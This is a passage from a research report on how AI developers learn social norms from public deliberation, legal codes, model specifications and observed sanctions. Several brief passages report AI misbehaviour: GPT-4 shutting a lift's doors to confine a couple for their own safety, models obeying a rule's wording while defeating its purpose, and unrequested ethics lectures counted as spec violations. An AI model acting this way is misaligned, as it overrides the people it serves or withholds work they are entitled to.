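Here *P* is how likely the person thinks outcome *o* is if the AI follows the rule, and *V* is how much they value that outcome. A vote shows at most whether the total is higher with the rule than without it, and many combinations of predictions and values fit the same vote. Economists using the coordination game solve this problem by assuming that respondents want money. Konya and colleagues solve it by splitting the two judgments between different people, with the public deciding on objectives and experts working out which rules would achieve them.

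They tried this with about 600 Americans and seven mental health experts, for three kinds of mental health question that people ask chatbots:

1. About 300 members of the public contributed statements in an online discussion. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements that had high support even in the section of the population that liked them least.
2. The experts revised the objectives in a two-hour workshop.
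3. Another 300 or so members of the public voted on them. The researchers kept those with more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in the least favourable section.
4. The experts drew up rules with GPT-4's help and judged whether each rule would help, hurt or not affect each objective.

The objectives name outcomes that the chatbot should bring about or avoid, and values it should respect in doing so. Between 96 and 98 per cent of the public supported each final set, with at least 92 per cent support in every section of the population the researchers examined. An earlier process had produced a policy on mental health with 76 per cent support. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating the two judgments raised support, but they didn't test this by asking the same public about both rules and objectives. People may also find objectives easier to accept because objectives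 leave the hard decisions to somebody else.

GPT-4o grades how well a chatbot's reply follows each rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it. The reply's score is an average of these grades, with more weight on rules the experts thought would help. For example, if two rules apply and a reply gets 1 on the rule weighted 0.6 and −0.5 on the rule weighted 0.2, its score is (0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8, or about 0.63. On 65 replies, these scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the experts' judgments of whether the reply served the objectives, which is good agreement on a small sample. A developer could use the scores in training, though Konya and colleagues did not train a model.

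The argument about Alice and Bob weakens the content claim, since a vote on a rule is partly a forecast. But the remedy of leaving forecasts to experts helps the other side, because the public then says only what it wants to happen, which is close to a preference. The method also suits new policies better than existing norms. If the experts found a better way to keep dinner guests comfortable than leaving the last slice, they would replace the rule, but the guests would still frown at anyone who took the last slice.

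| Process | What people write | Where votes, ratings or comparisons enter | Who settles the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Statements about how the AI should behave | Agree, disagree or pass on statements; the votes define the opinion groups and select the statements | The researchers |
| Moral graph elicitation | Answers in an interview | Which of two values is wiser in a situation | A chatbot, from the interview |
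| Habermas Machine | Opinions and criticisms of drafts | Preferences between group statements | A language model |
| Chain of Alignment | Statements by the public; rules by experts | Public support for statements and objectives; experts' ratings of rules | GPT-4 and the experts |

### Principles from people's reasons

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to infer annotators' principles from a large set of comparisons. A language model looks at pairs of replies and the annotators' picks, suggests principles that could explain the picks, and keeps the ones that predict them best. If this recovered the annotators' actual principles, a developer with such data would have little need to ask people for rules.

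*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Schertel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two replies to a nonsense message, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply apologises for not speaking the user's language and asks for the question in English. The other says that it doesn't know the words "flurk" and "glooben" and asks what they mean. An annotator picked the second and wrote that the first sounded snarky and dismissive. Without her explanation, the second reply's greater detail would account for her pick equally well, but a chatbot trained on a principle about detail would be rather different from one trained on a principle about tone.

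More picks narrow down which principles could explain them, but don't seem to single out one set. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, extracted principles from three datasets of comparisons with six sets of language models. Constitutions with considerably different content predicted the picks about equally well. None of the methods predicted very well. A language model that applied the extracted principles to new pairs agreed with people's picks 64.5 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

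Bell and colleagues therefore started from what people had written. A language model turned annotators' reasons for their picks into general principles, merged similar ones, and kept the five that best predicted the picks, so the selection still depended on comparisons. Another five principles came from PRISM, a survey in which people described in their own words how an AI should behave. As a baseline, the researchers extracted ten principles from the picks alone.

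Fifty-one people saw both constitutions. For themselves, 41 preferred the one based on written answers and ten preferred the baseline, and the result was almost the same for governing AI in the United States. On moral grounding, 43 rated the constitution based on written answers higher and two rated the baseline higher. But when another 50 people rated principles one at a time, without knowing which constitution each came from, their ratings showed no clear difference on most questions, and the baseline's principles scored slightly higher on fairness.

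This is weaker evidence for the value of reasons than it looks. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and those themes came mainly from the survey. Fewer than 1 per cent of the annotators' reasons mentioned fairness and 2.5 per cent mentioned safety, compared with about 11 per cent for each in PRISM. The new constitution may have won because Bell and colleagues asked people an open question about how AI should behave, not because they asked annotators why they picked a reply. They didn't test a constitution based on reasons alone.

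Comparisons can still miss some standards, which counts against relying on them. Bell and colleagues point out that if a model already behaves well in some respect, both its replies will be fine in that respect, and annotators will have no reason to mention it. An open question can bring up those standards.

The researchers also trained two copies of a small language model, Mistral 7B, on the two constitutions. The copies did equally well in tests of general knowledge and social bias. When given 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the copy trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of its replies, compared with 37 per cent for the baseline copy. The researchers classified the replies themselves. The result may again be due more to the principles about harm from the survey than to annotators' reasons.

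In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) also look for the reasons behind comparisons, but they get them from simulated personas that debate each pair of outputs. On two collections of judgments about creative work, the resulting principles predicted people's preferences better on average than principles from a single explanation did. Despite its name, the method involves no public participation. If anything, the result slightly helps the reductionist, because the method improved predictions without asking people for their reasons. But better predictions don't show that the simulated reasons are the right ones, and the annotators who preferred the new constitutions were also language models.

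### Aggregation one level up

All this can look like preference aggregation, with people voting on rules for outputs instead of on the outputs themselves. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer et al. (2024) argue that social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's input into a collective decision, applies to high-level principles as well as to preferences over outputs. Those who run the processes often talk about preferences too. Huang and colleagues say they want a model whose behaviour is consistent with "a public's preferences", and Anthropic, in its post about *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes the points where the public departed from the company's constitution as "different preferences".

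Defenders reply that nobody could recover the wording, the reasons or the acceptance from the votes. They are clearly right about the wording. If someone deleted the text of the 275 Polis statements and kept the votes, a program could still work out that statement 117, say, belonged in the constitution, but nobody could train a model on that statement without its text. RLHF has the same limitation, since a table of picks is useless without the replies. But a language model writes those replies, whereas participants wrote most of the Polis statements. The reductionist can call having participants write them a better way to draw up the list of options. That answer works for Polis, where each statement comes from one person, but it is less convincing for the friends, whose rule about the cook came from what they told each other.

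The wording of a set of principles doesn't settle what they require. When Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to a language model and to a program that counted one vote per principle, the two results matched on only 73 per cent of the pairs. Clearer principles raised the figure to 78 per cent. A list of rules doesn't specify which takes priority when two conflict, so whoever applies it has to decide. In the cake example, "Be honest" and "Be polite" may conflict over whether a guest should admit that she wants the slice.

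Agreement on a text can also hide disagreement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the answers that 1,500 people in 75 countries gave to PRISM's open question. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent, but some meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions between AI agents representing simulated people, and found that the agents agreed on a policy text at the first opportunity. Disagreement lasted only when the researchers asked the agents to divide a fixed budget. Simulated people may be easier to please than real ones, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about near-unanimous support for broad objectives. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests marking each provision as settled, contested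 or underdetermined, so that disagreement stays on record.

The case for asking people for their reasons is stronger. The flurk example shows that one pick can have several explanations, and Clifford and colleagues found the same problem across whole datasets. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that people often distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if a user asks, a distinction they can't express by picking between two replies. But someone has to interpret what people write. Two researchers who independently classified a sample of the PRISM answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. And the best-known process, Collective Constitutional AI, did not use participants' reasons.

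As for acceptance, people seem to care how a group reaches a decision. Anthis and colleagues tested three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget for AI safety: discussing it themselves with four AI agents, having an agent interview them and speak for them, or telling a single AI model what they wanted and letting it decide. Most preferred to take part themselves. Being represented by an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. However, participants may have been more satisfied partly because they got more of what they wanted. The other members of the group were also all AI agents, not people.

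Participants also changed their views about the budget, and did so most when they took part in the discussion directly. Comparisons collected beforehand would have missed their final views. The reductionist can answer that the developer should collect comparisons afterwards and treat deliberation as a way to get better-informed preferences. That is a reasonable use of deliberation, but discussion does more than inform people. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence on the outcome.

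A later comparison still wouldn't show acceptance. Our guest may vote against letting the cook decide, lose, and follow the rule from then on because her friends agreed to it. Her vote records her preference, and she would probably vote the same way again. Klingefjord and colleagues come closest to providing evidence of acceptance, since most of their participants called the result fair whether or not their own value won. But calling a result fair is not a commitment to abide by it, and none of these studies followed participants to see whether they would hold an AI system, or each other, to the rules. A developer who wants to know whether people accept a rule can ask for a yes or a no, as the format claim says, but has to ask this separately from the vote on which rule they like best.

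## The case that laws, codes and policies already contain the norms

To get the friends' rule about the cook, a developer would have to bring them together and let them talk. But legislatures, professional bodies and companies have already published rules about fraud, copyright, patients' privacy and much else, and a developer can read these without recruiting respondents. This seems to be the simplest reply to the format claim.

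The reply combines the claim that a developer can train an AI system on a written rule without comparison data with the claim that written rules show what a group's social norms are. These claims should be kept separate. Suppose a note on the host's fridge reads "Offer the last piece round before you take it." A developer could train a chatbot on the note even if none of the guests had ever seen it, but then the note wouldn't record a norm they share.

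Researchers often learn about norms indirectly instead of reading them in laws, codes or policies. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) surveys 281 computational linguistics papers on making AI behave in socially desirable ways. In the 75 that treat alignment as optimising preferences, people's preference ratings are typically the only source of norms.

### From a text to a training signal

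To train a chatbot on the fridge note, a developer could take these steps:

1. Have a language model write situations in which the rule matters, such as a dinner with one slice left and a guest who has eaten nothing.
2. Have the chatbot advise the guest in each situation.
3. Have a second model, the grader, score each reply against the note.
4. Adjust the chatbot so that replies with high scores become more likely.

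Nobody compares two replies at any point, and the note is the only thing a person had to write.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic also used for the publicly drafted constitution, is more elaborate. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) describe its two phases in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, the developer starts with a model that follows even harmful instructions and gives it requests that invite harmful replies. A copy of the model criticises each reply using one principle drawn at random from the constitution, and the original model revises the reply. After several rounds with different principles, the developer trains a new model on the revisions. In the second phase, a model compares pairs of replies in place of the annotators used in RLHF, again using one random principle at a time.

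The second phase therefore uses comparisons, and a reductionist can point out that an ordinary reward model can learn from them. But a model, not a respondent, makes the choices by applying a text. They reflect the text, plus whatever the model has learned from human writing about how people use words such as "harmful".

Two other methods don't need pairs. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) summarises *rule-based rewards*, which break a specification into small yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains profanity". Language models classify each statement as true or false, according to *SpecAlign* (2026), and the developer combines the answers with explicit rules for ranking replies. For the fridge note, one statement might be "advises offering the slice round" and another "insults the host". A rule could rank replies for which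 only the first is true above all others. Somebody still has to decide on that order, but they can write it down once as a general rule instead of picking between thousands of replies.

In *deliberative alignment*, the developer trains a model to reason through the text of a safety specification before it answers. OpenAI says this helps the model apply its training to new situations but isn't a complete solution.

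### Where people still judge replies

Human comparisons can still enter all three methods, mostly through training that happens before or alongside the work with the text.

| Method | How the text produces a signal | Where human comparisons can still enter |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | A model criticises, revises and compares replies, using one principle at a time | The earlier training that makes the starting model helpful |
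| Rule-based rewards | A model checks yes-or-no statements about each reply | An ordinary reward model for helpfulness, if the developer adds one to the rule-based score |
| Deliberative alignment | The model learns to reason through the specification before answering | Any earlier RLHF, including in the training of a model that grades replies |

It is hard to tell how much the leading developers still rely on such comparisons. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude models use the constitution to write conversations in which it might be relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can train later models on all of these, but the post doesn't state how much human comparison data remains. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany complains that the constitution itself gives little context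 on how Anthropic incorporates it into training. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it an interface, not an implementation, and explains that OpenAI avoids tying it to an exact training recipe.

Academic researchers have been more open about using models for this work. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used generative AI to build a scoring rubric from a constitution, write questions and candidate responses, score the responses and produce preferences guided by the constitution. This is good evidence that a developer can turn a text into a training signal without new human comparisons.

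People still test whether models follow the text. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a test with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses or topics in the Model Spec. In one prompt, a developer has told a chatbot to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. The chatbot complies only if it replies with a single haiku. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It scores each reply five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. By this measure, compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

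To check the rubrics, people labelled hypothetical replies as compliant or non-compliant. These labels are ratings on a two-point scale, as the format claim predicts. But the standard came from the text, and the labels were used to check the grading.

### Law as a lower bound

The most ambitious version of this view looks to the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey research on designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. They trace part of it to a 2022 proposal by John Nay, whom they cite for the idea that law can help make AI systems more predictable because it already helps people to trust each other when they lack information. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 for law-following AI. One approach that Kolt and colleagues associate with them is to amend the law so that it places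 duties on AI systems themselves. (O'Keefe also contributed to the 2026 survey.)

Kolt and colleagues describe three ways to use the law. A developer can train an AI system to comply with the law's content, borrow lawyers' methods for interpreting unclear rules, or copy legal structures. Agency law, for example, limits what an employee may do on an employer's behalf and sometimes requires the employee to ask for clarification. Similar rules would be useful for an assistant that spends its user's money.

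The first of these is closest to this report's subject. A system would follow the rules that would bind a human doing the same job, whether or not those rules legally apply to it. An assistant writing an advertisement would make no fraudulent claims, and one building a website would not copy photographs without permission. The developer has to choose the jurisdiction, the areas of law and the method of interpretation. If our guest in Germany asks for help from a chatbot that an American company runs on servers in Ireland, the developer could choose the law of at least three countries.

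The case for aligning AI systems with the law rests mainly on legitimacy. In a democracy, laws come from a public and accountable process, whereas companies write most alignment policies themselves. This is a good reason to want an AI system to obey the law, whether or not the law matches people's social norms. An obscure tax rule, for example, may be legitimate even though hardly anyone has heard of it. Someone could therefore fully accept legal alignment and still doubt that statutes can be used to measure norms.

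Kolt and colleagues themselves call legal alignment a "lower bound" because law covers only a small subset of a community's values. They also think that an aligned system should clearly refuse to comply with some laws, such as those supporting slavery or genocide. A developer needs a standard other than the law to identify such laws.

### A blood test and a tobacco company

Professional codes are narrower than the law and often closer to what people in a role expect of each other. Codes of medical ethics commonly forbid doctors to disclose a patient's information without consent, except in cases such as a serious risk to someone else. Suppose a clinic's assistant has access to patient records, and a woman writes, "My brother came in yesterday. What did his blood test show?" She would prefer to be told, and an annotator choosing the more helpful of two replies might well pick the one that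 gives the result.

Under the code, the assistant should decline to disclose the result unless the brother has agreed. A grader can check whether the reply contains the result. This gives the developer a limit on what is acceptable without asking anyone for comparisons, but someone had to decide that a code for doctors should apply to software.

The exception is harder to apply. If the test shows an infection the sister could catch, someone has to judge whether the risk to her is serious. Researchers can also lose exceptions when they turn a long text into rules that a grader can check. *BMMS* (2026), a study of how well language models comply with written policies, gives an example from a developer's specification. The extracted rule kept a prohibition but omitted the clause exempting cases where compliance would enable a worse harm.

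The Model Spec, which covers ChatGPT, is an example of a platform policy. In one of its examples, a user asks for help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. A compliant reply helps with the plan, while a reply that first asks the user to consider the ethics of selling tobacco is a violation, because OpenAI wants its models to assume good intentions and not be judgmental.

This example closely resembles an RLHF record, since it has a message, two replies and a verdict on which is better. A reductionist can fairly say that the text still contains comparison data. But the example contains more information than an ordinary comparison, because OpenAI marks one reply as acceptable and the other as unacceptable and gives the principle behind the verdict. OpenAI also keeps the number of such examples small.

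The two texts differ more as evidence of norms. Most patients and doctors probably expect medical confidentiality, so the code and the norm seem to match. The tobacco policy is a company's decision. OpenAI collects public feedback on the Model Spec, but many people might still think that a decent adviser would at least mention lung cancer. A developer can't tell from either text alone whether the people it affects share the standard.

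### How consistently models interpret rules

Words such as "reasonable", "serious" and "harm" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. He et al. gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift, along with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. In the scenario, the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, the model shut the doors to keep them inside for their own safety. When told that some time had passed, it let them out under the same rule, because continued confinement risked doing more harm than good.

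To measure how often such differences arise, He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as rules that a single response could either follow or break. Five language models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85 per cent of them.

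Unanimity among five judges is a strict test. If each judge independently gave the usual answer 90 per cent of the time, they would still disagree in about 41 per cent of cases. But for them to disagree in 85 per cent of cases, each would have to depart from the usual answer about a third of the time. A rule that models apply so differently is a poor training signal. The five judges were open models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

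Courts limit this kind of disagreement by following precedent and agreed methods of interpretation. He and colleagues tried something similar by instructing all five judges to use the same method, such as reading a rule narrowly or in light of its purpose. This generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though some methods worked only for some of them.

They also tried rewording rules. For this they had one model judge each conversation under 12 methods of interpretation and measured disagreement with Shannon entropy:

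$$H = -\sum_{y} P(y) \log P(y)$$

Here *P(y)* is the share of the 12 interpretations that lead to verdict *y*. With two possible verdicts and base-2 logarithms, the score is 0 if all 12 agree, 1 if they split evenly, and about 0.41 if one differs from the rest. The average score for a rule about minimising "overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.413 to 0.033 after a language model reworded the rule to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm.

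Rewording a rule to make judgments more consistent can also weaken it. One original rule required every response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The reworded rule only forbids promoting or condoning them, and disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A cake recipe, for example, could be judged to break the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly complies with the reworded one. Most of the seven people who checked the rewordings found no substantial shift in meaning in the versions that He and colleagues selected. He and colleagues concede, however, that consistent judgments may still not be what the rule's author intended.

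Precise rules are easier to evaluate. *SpecEval* (2025) says it is straightforward to check OpenAI's guideline that refusals should typically be one sentence long, and gives an example on which all the judge models agree. With broader sets of rules, the results can depend heavily on which model is the judge. In *BMMS*, three judge models found that GPT-4o violated hard constraints in OpenAI's own specification on 9, 14 and 17 of 40 test prompts.

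Models may also follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. For example, a guest who murmurs "Anyone want this?" while everyone else is in the kitchen has technically offered the slice to the others. Kolt and colleagues suggest training systems in accepted legal reasoning to prevent this, but they think current systems' legal reasoning is too limited for this to work reliably yet.

Applying open terms therefore requires judgment, but not necessarily comparison or rating data. A developer could ask people whether a given risk counts as serious, and their answers would be ratings. A court settles the same question by publishing a decision with reasons, which later courts can apply to new cases. A developer can do the same, as OpenAI does when it adds a worked example to the Model Spec.

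### Votes behind the text

A statute originates in comparisons, as a reductionist might point out, because legislators choose between a bill and existing law. But as with the Polis statements, the developer trains on the text, not on the record of who voted for it.

The way legislators vote weakens the claim that a statute shows people's norms. A legislator may support a bill in return for help with another one. Vague wording also makes a bill easier to pass, because each side can vote for its own preferred reading. A large majority may therefore agree on a bill's wording without agreeing on how people should behave.

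### Rules that are out of date

An AI system that looks up the current law will keep up with amendments. But the law tends to lag behind technology, a delay that lawyers call the pacing problem. Company policies can change faster. OpenAI's Model Spec usually describes behaviour zero to three months ahead of the company's current models, though OpenAI says that training may lag behind the text.

A simple model shows how such delays add up. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose values change while their AI assistants try to keep track. If *V* is a person's values and *M* is the assistant's record of them, the record changes at each step according to

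$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,M(t) + \lambda\,V(t)$$

where *λ* is how quickly the assistant learns. If the person's values move steadily by an amount *v* per step, the record ends up trailing them by *v*/*λ*. With *λ* at 0.1, it is ten steps behind. A text that nobody revises has a *λ* of zero, so the gap keeps growing.

Tomašev and colleagues found in a simulation that an assistant with an outdated record can also hold its user back, because people are influenced by the advice they get. They modelled personal assistants rather than written rules, and a simulation can't show how strong the effect is in real life. But a chatbot that teaches an old rule to millions of people could plausibly help that rule persist.

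To correct an outdated rule, somebody has to notice that practice has changed and revise the text. User complaints may be enough to reveal the change. A developer who wants to be more systematic can survey people about what others now expect. The answers may be ratings, but nobody needs to compare replies.

### Rules that nobody wrote

No statute says who gets the last slice of cake, and few households have a written rule about it. A defender of written rules can answer that general principles, such as being considerate, cover such cases. Anthropic now prefers explaining its reasons to listing standalone rules, partly because specific rules can work badly in situations that the people who wrote them didn't foresee.

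But an assistant can't tell from the principle whether taking the slice is considerate in this company. The model may have learned the local custom from novels, etiquette columns or forum posts. If so, the developer is relying on writing that no institution adopted as a rule, and the model may have learned the wrong group's custom. If nobody has written about the custom, the developer has to ask people or watch them. Comparison data is most likely to return at this point, although respondents could also give a rule of thumb in their own words.

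### Rules that people ignore

People routinely break some written rules, so those rules don't match a norm. Kolt and colleagues note that lawmakers generally expect only partial enforcement, and that a self-driving car that obeyed every traffic law could disrupt practices that the public and lawmakers implicitly endorse, such as breaking the speed limit in a medical emergency.

Everyday speeding is more ambiguous. Drivers on a road with a limit of 100 kilometres an hour may all do 110. They may do so believing that others disapprove, in which case the limit is still part of their normative expectations. Or they may think 110 is proper and be annoyed by anyone who drives at 100. The sign is the same in both cases, so a developer has to learn from the drivers which one applies. Measuring their speed would show what they do, and asking them would show what they think others expect. Neither requires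 comparisons between an AI system's outputs. The developer could also check whether the police enforce a higher limit than the posted one, for example by fining only drivers who go faster than 115.

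## The case that norms can be read from sanctions

Police fines can show a road's real speed limit, whatever the sign says. Police enforce few social norms, but people frown, complain, gossip and stop inviting offenders. Some researchers think a learner can infer a group's norms by watching who gets this treatment and for what, without asking anyone to answer a survey or pick between two replies.

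### Acceptable and unacceptable conduct

Much of the theory comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University. In *Alignment is social*, the abstract of her 2025 talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, she objects, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do, to basing alignment on individual preferences, even aggregated ones. She argues that human societies get people to behave well by classifying conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, not by giving everyone the same preferences or average ones. People then adjust their behaviour to fit the classification. The classification comes from social processes she calls institutions, which can be formal, like a court, or informal, like friends grumbling about a guest on the way home.

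In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), including Hadfield, add that the classification covers almost everything people do. Being allowed to choose your own books is as much a norm as being forbidden to read blasphemous ones. If so, a learner can also learn from the absence of punishment, because conduct that people see and don't punish is probably acceptable. This provides a zero point between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, which comparisons lack.

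*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2026) defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions. By this definition, a standard that everyone believes in but nobody enforces is not a norm, though it would be one if social norms were defined as commonly believed standards. The definition also allows norms to be arbitrary. Researchers in this tradition use the term "silly rules" for rules, such as dress codes, that do nobody any direct good but are enforced as seriously as rules against real harm. A newcomer can't deduce a silly rule from what people need or enjoy, so she has to watch how they respond to violations.

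### Working back from conduct to rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, show how a program could do this. (Tan Zhi-Xuan also led the critique of preference-based alignment.) Their learner assumes that the others pursue their own desires but mostly comply with a shared set of rules. It then works like this:

1. It starts with a list of candidate rules, each with a low probability. Some are prohibitions, and others are obligations to do something within a certain time.
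2. For each rule, it calculates what the others would probably do if that rule were in force.
3. It compares this with what they actually do, and raises or lowers the rule's probability.
4. It complies with any rule whose probability passes a threshold.

The second and third steps use these formulas:

$$P(a \mid \nu) \propto e^{Q^{\nu}(a)} \qquad\qquad P(\nu \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \nu)\, P(\nu)$$

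Here *ν* is a candidate rule, *a* is the person's action, and *Q* is how good that action is for the person over time, including the penalty for breaking the rule.

Suppose taking the last slice is worth 2 to a hungry guest, leaving it is worth 0, and a rule against taking it would make taking it worth 4 less. She leaves the slice about 12 per cent of the time without the rule and about 88 per cent of the time with it, so seeing her leave it multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 7. But if she is so full that eating the slice would be worth −2 even without a rule, she would usually leave it anyway, and seeing her do so multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Compliance is therefore good evidence of a rule only when the learner knows that the person wanted to do something else.

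A reductionist will notice that the first formula is the choice model again. Here, though, the learner uses the choices to infer a yes-or-no rule that applies to everyone, while each person keeps her own desires.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated orchard, where agents collect apples and the trees stop producing fruit if nobody cleans the river. Three experienced agents followed five rules, including one that required cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30 per cent dirty. A fourth agent watched them for 300 steps while considering 68 candidate rules. It learned most of the five, whereas methods that learn by trial and error had needed millions of steps.

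The learner also picked up many rules that nobody was following. By the end it had learned 83 per cent of the five real rules on average, but these made up only 32 per cent of its rules. Some of the extra rules overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidences. For example, the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55 per cent dirty, and the learner inferred that moving at such times was forbidden. It also gave a real rule, the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner, an average probability of only 0.4, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to pay and often failed.

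### Adding punishment

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, no agent punishes another, but the two researchers point out that sanctions could be added. Sanctions would be both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it. Using them as evidence requires only a probability of punishment under each hypothesis about the norms.

Suppose the host's brother takes the last slice without asking at five dinners, and somebody tells him off at three of them. If the group has a rule against this, people punish 60 per cent of violations. If somebody at the table merely dislikes it, he gets told off 10 per cent of the time. The evidence then favours the rule by

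$$\frac{0.6^3 \times 0.4^2}{0.1^3 \times 0.9^2} = \frac{0.03456}{0.00081} \approx 43 \text{ to } 1$$

A learner who began with even odds should now be about 98 per cent sure of the rule. One who began by thinking the rule a tenth as likely as mere dislike should be about 81 per cent sure. If the brother had got away with it four times out of five, the same numbers would favour mere dislike by about 4 to 1.

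The result depends heavily on the two percentages. If mere dislike led to a telling-off 30 per cent of the time, three tellings-off in five dinners would favour the rule by less than 3 to 1. The calculation also treats the dinners as independent. If the same irritable cousin did the telling-off each time, the evidence would reflect the cousin's temper more than the group's norms.

Punishment could help correct both mistakes in the orchard. If the others reproach a farmer who fails to pay, the obligation is probably in force, no matter how often farmers fail to pay. If somebody moves while the river is filthy and nobody objects, the apparent prohibition was probably a coincidence.

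### Agents that learn from each other's punishments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave their simulated agents a way to punish. In one of their two games, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it fills, so everyone does best if the group settles on one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating.

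Any agent can zap another within range, which freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removes the target for a while and deducts 10 points from its score. Vinitsky and colleagues counted every zap as disapproval and every unused opportunity to zap as approval, and made all these events public. Each agent trained a classifier on the events to predict whether the group would disapprove of what another agent was doing. It then received a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted disapproval, and a penalty for zapping when it didn't.

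Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier concentrated more on a single colour than groups without it, and earned more in total. Both kinds of group zapped about equally often, so the benefit must have come from a change in whom they zapped. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, groups with the classifier also did better over ten runs. Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did worse than agents with access to all punishments, but better than agents with no classifier.

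Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If a group happened to plant blue early on and punished those who didn't, the classifiers learned to label blue as approved, and the agents enforced it. A developer who knew only which berries the agents preferred would never predict this norm. This is a clear but artificial counterexample to the content claim, because Vinitsky and colleagues built in the agents' motive to punish as the group does.

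The study gives more support to the other two claims. Each record is a choice between zapping and not zapping. The classifier's training loss is the negative log of the probability it assigned to the agent's choice, much like a reward model's loss. Developers can therefore use familiar training methods to learn from sanctions, as long as they record what the agent was responding to each time.

### Unwritten rules on Reddit

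Moderators of online forums leave a large record of real sanctions. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) logged Reddit comments as people posted them, then checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They analysed 2,831,664 removed comments from 100 Reddit forums, collected over ten months.

For each forum, they trained a classifier on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. The classifiers averaged a moderate 71.4 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed removals and false alarms. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to predict, for example, whether moderators of a science forum would remove a comment from a basketball forum. They grouped forums whose classifiers made similar predictions. Finally, a program sorted the comments into topics, and three people read samples from each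 topic and wrote down which norm the comments had broken.

They found eight norms across nearly all the forums, including norms against personal attacks and racist or homophobic abuse. Another 21 applied in groups of forums and 15 in single ones. Many of these norms are not in any written rules. Moderators of AskReddit, a question-and-answer forum, removed references to historical events although no rule forbade them. In some forums, moderators removed comments that only said thank you, perhaps because they add clutter. Someone writing a questionnaire about good manners would be unlikely to think of asking whether thank-you comments are unwelcome.

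The record does not include the moderators' reasons, so people had to word each norm themselves, and they couldn't do so for 32 of the 100 topics. A program that looks for banned words also made some of the removals. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) trained classifiers on the same removals without any survey, but then relied on crowd workers to check the classifiers by labeling a sample of the comments they had picked out.

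### The punisher's taste or the group's rule

In the choice formalism, a punishment means that the punisher ranks the conduct she expected above the conduct she saw. On Hadfield's view, the punishment is evidence of how the group classifies that conduct. When the host frowns at her brother over the last slice, both readings fit, because there may be a rule about taking it or she may have wanted it herself.

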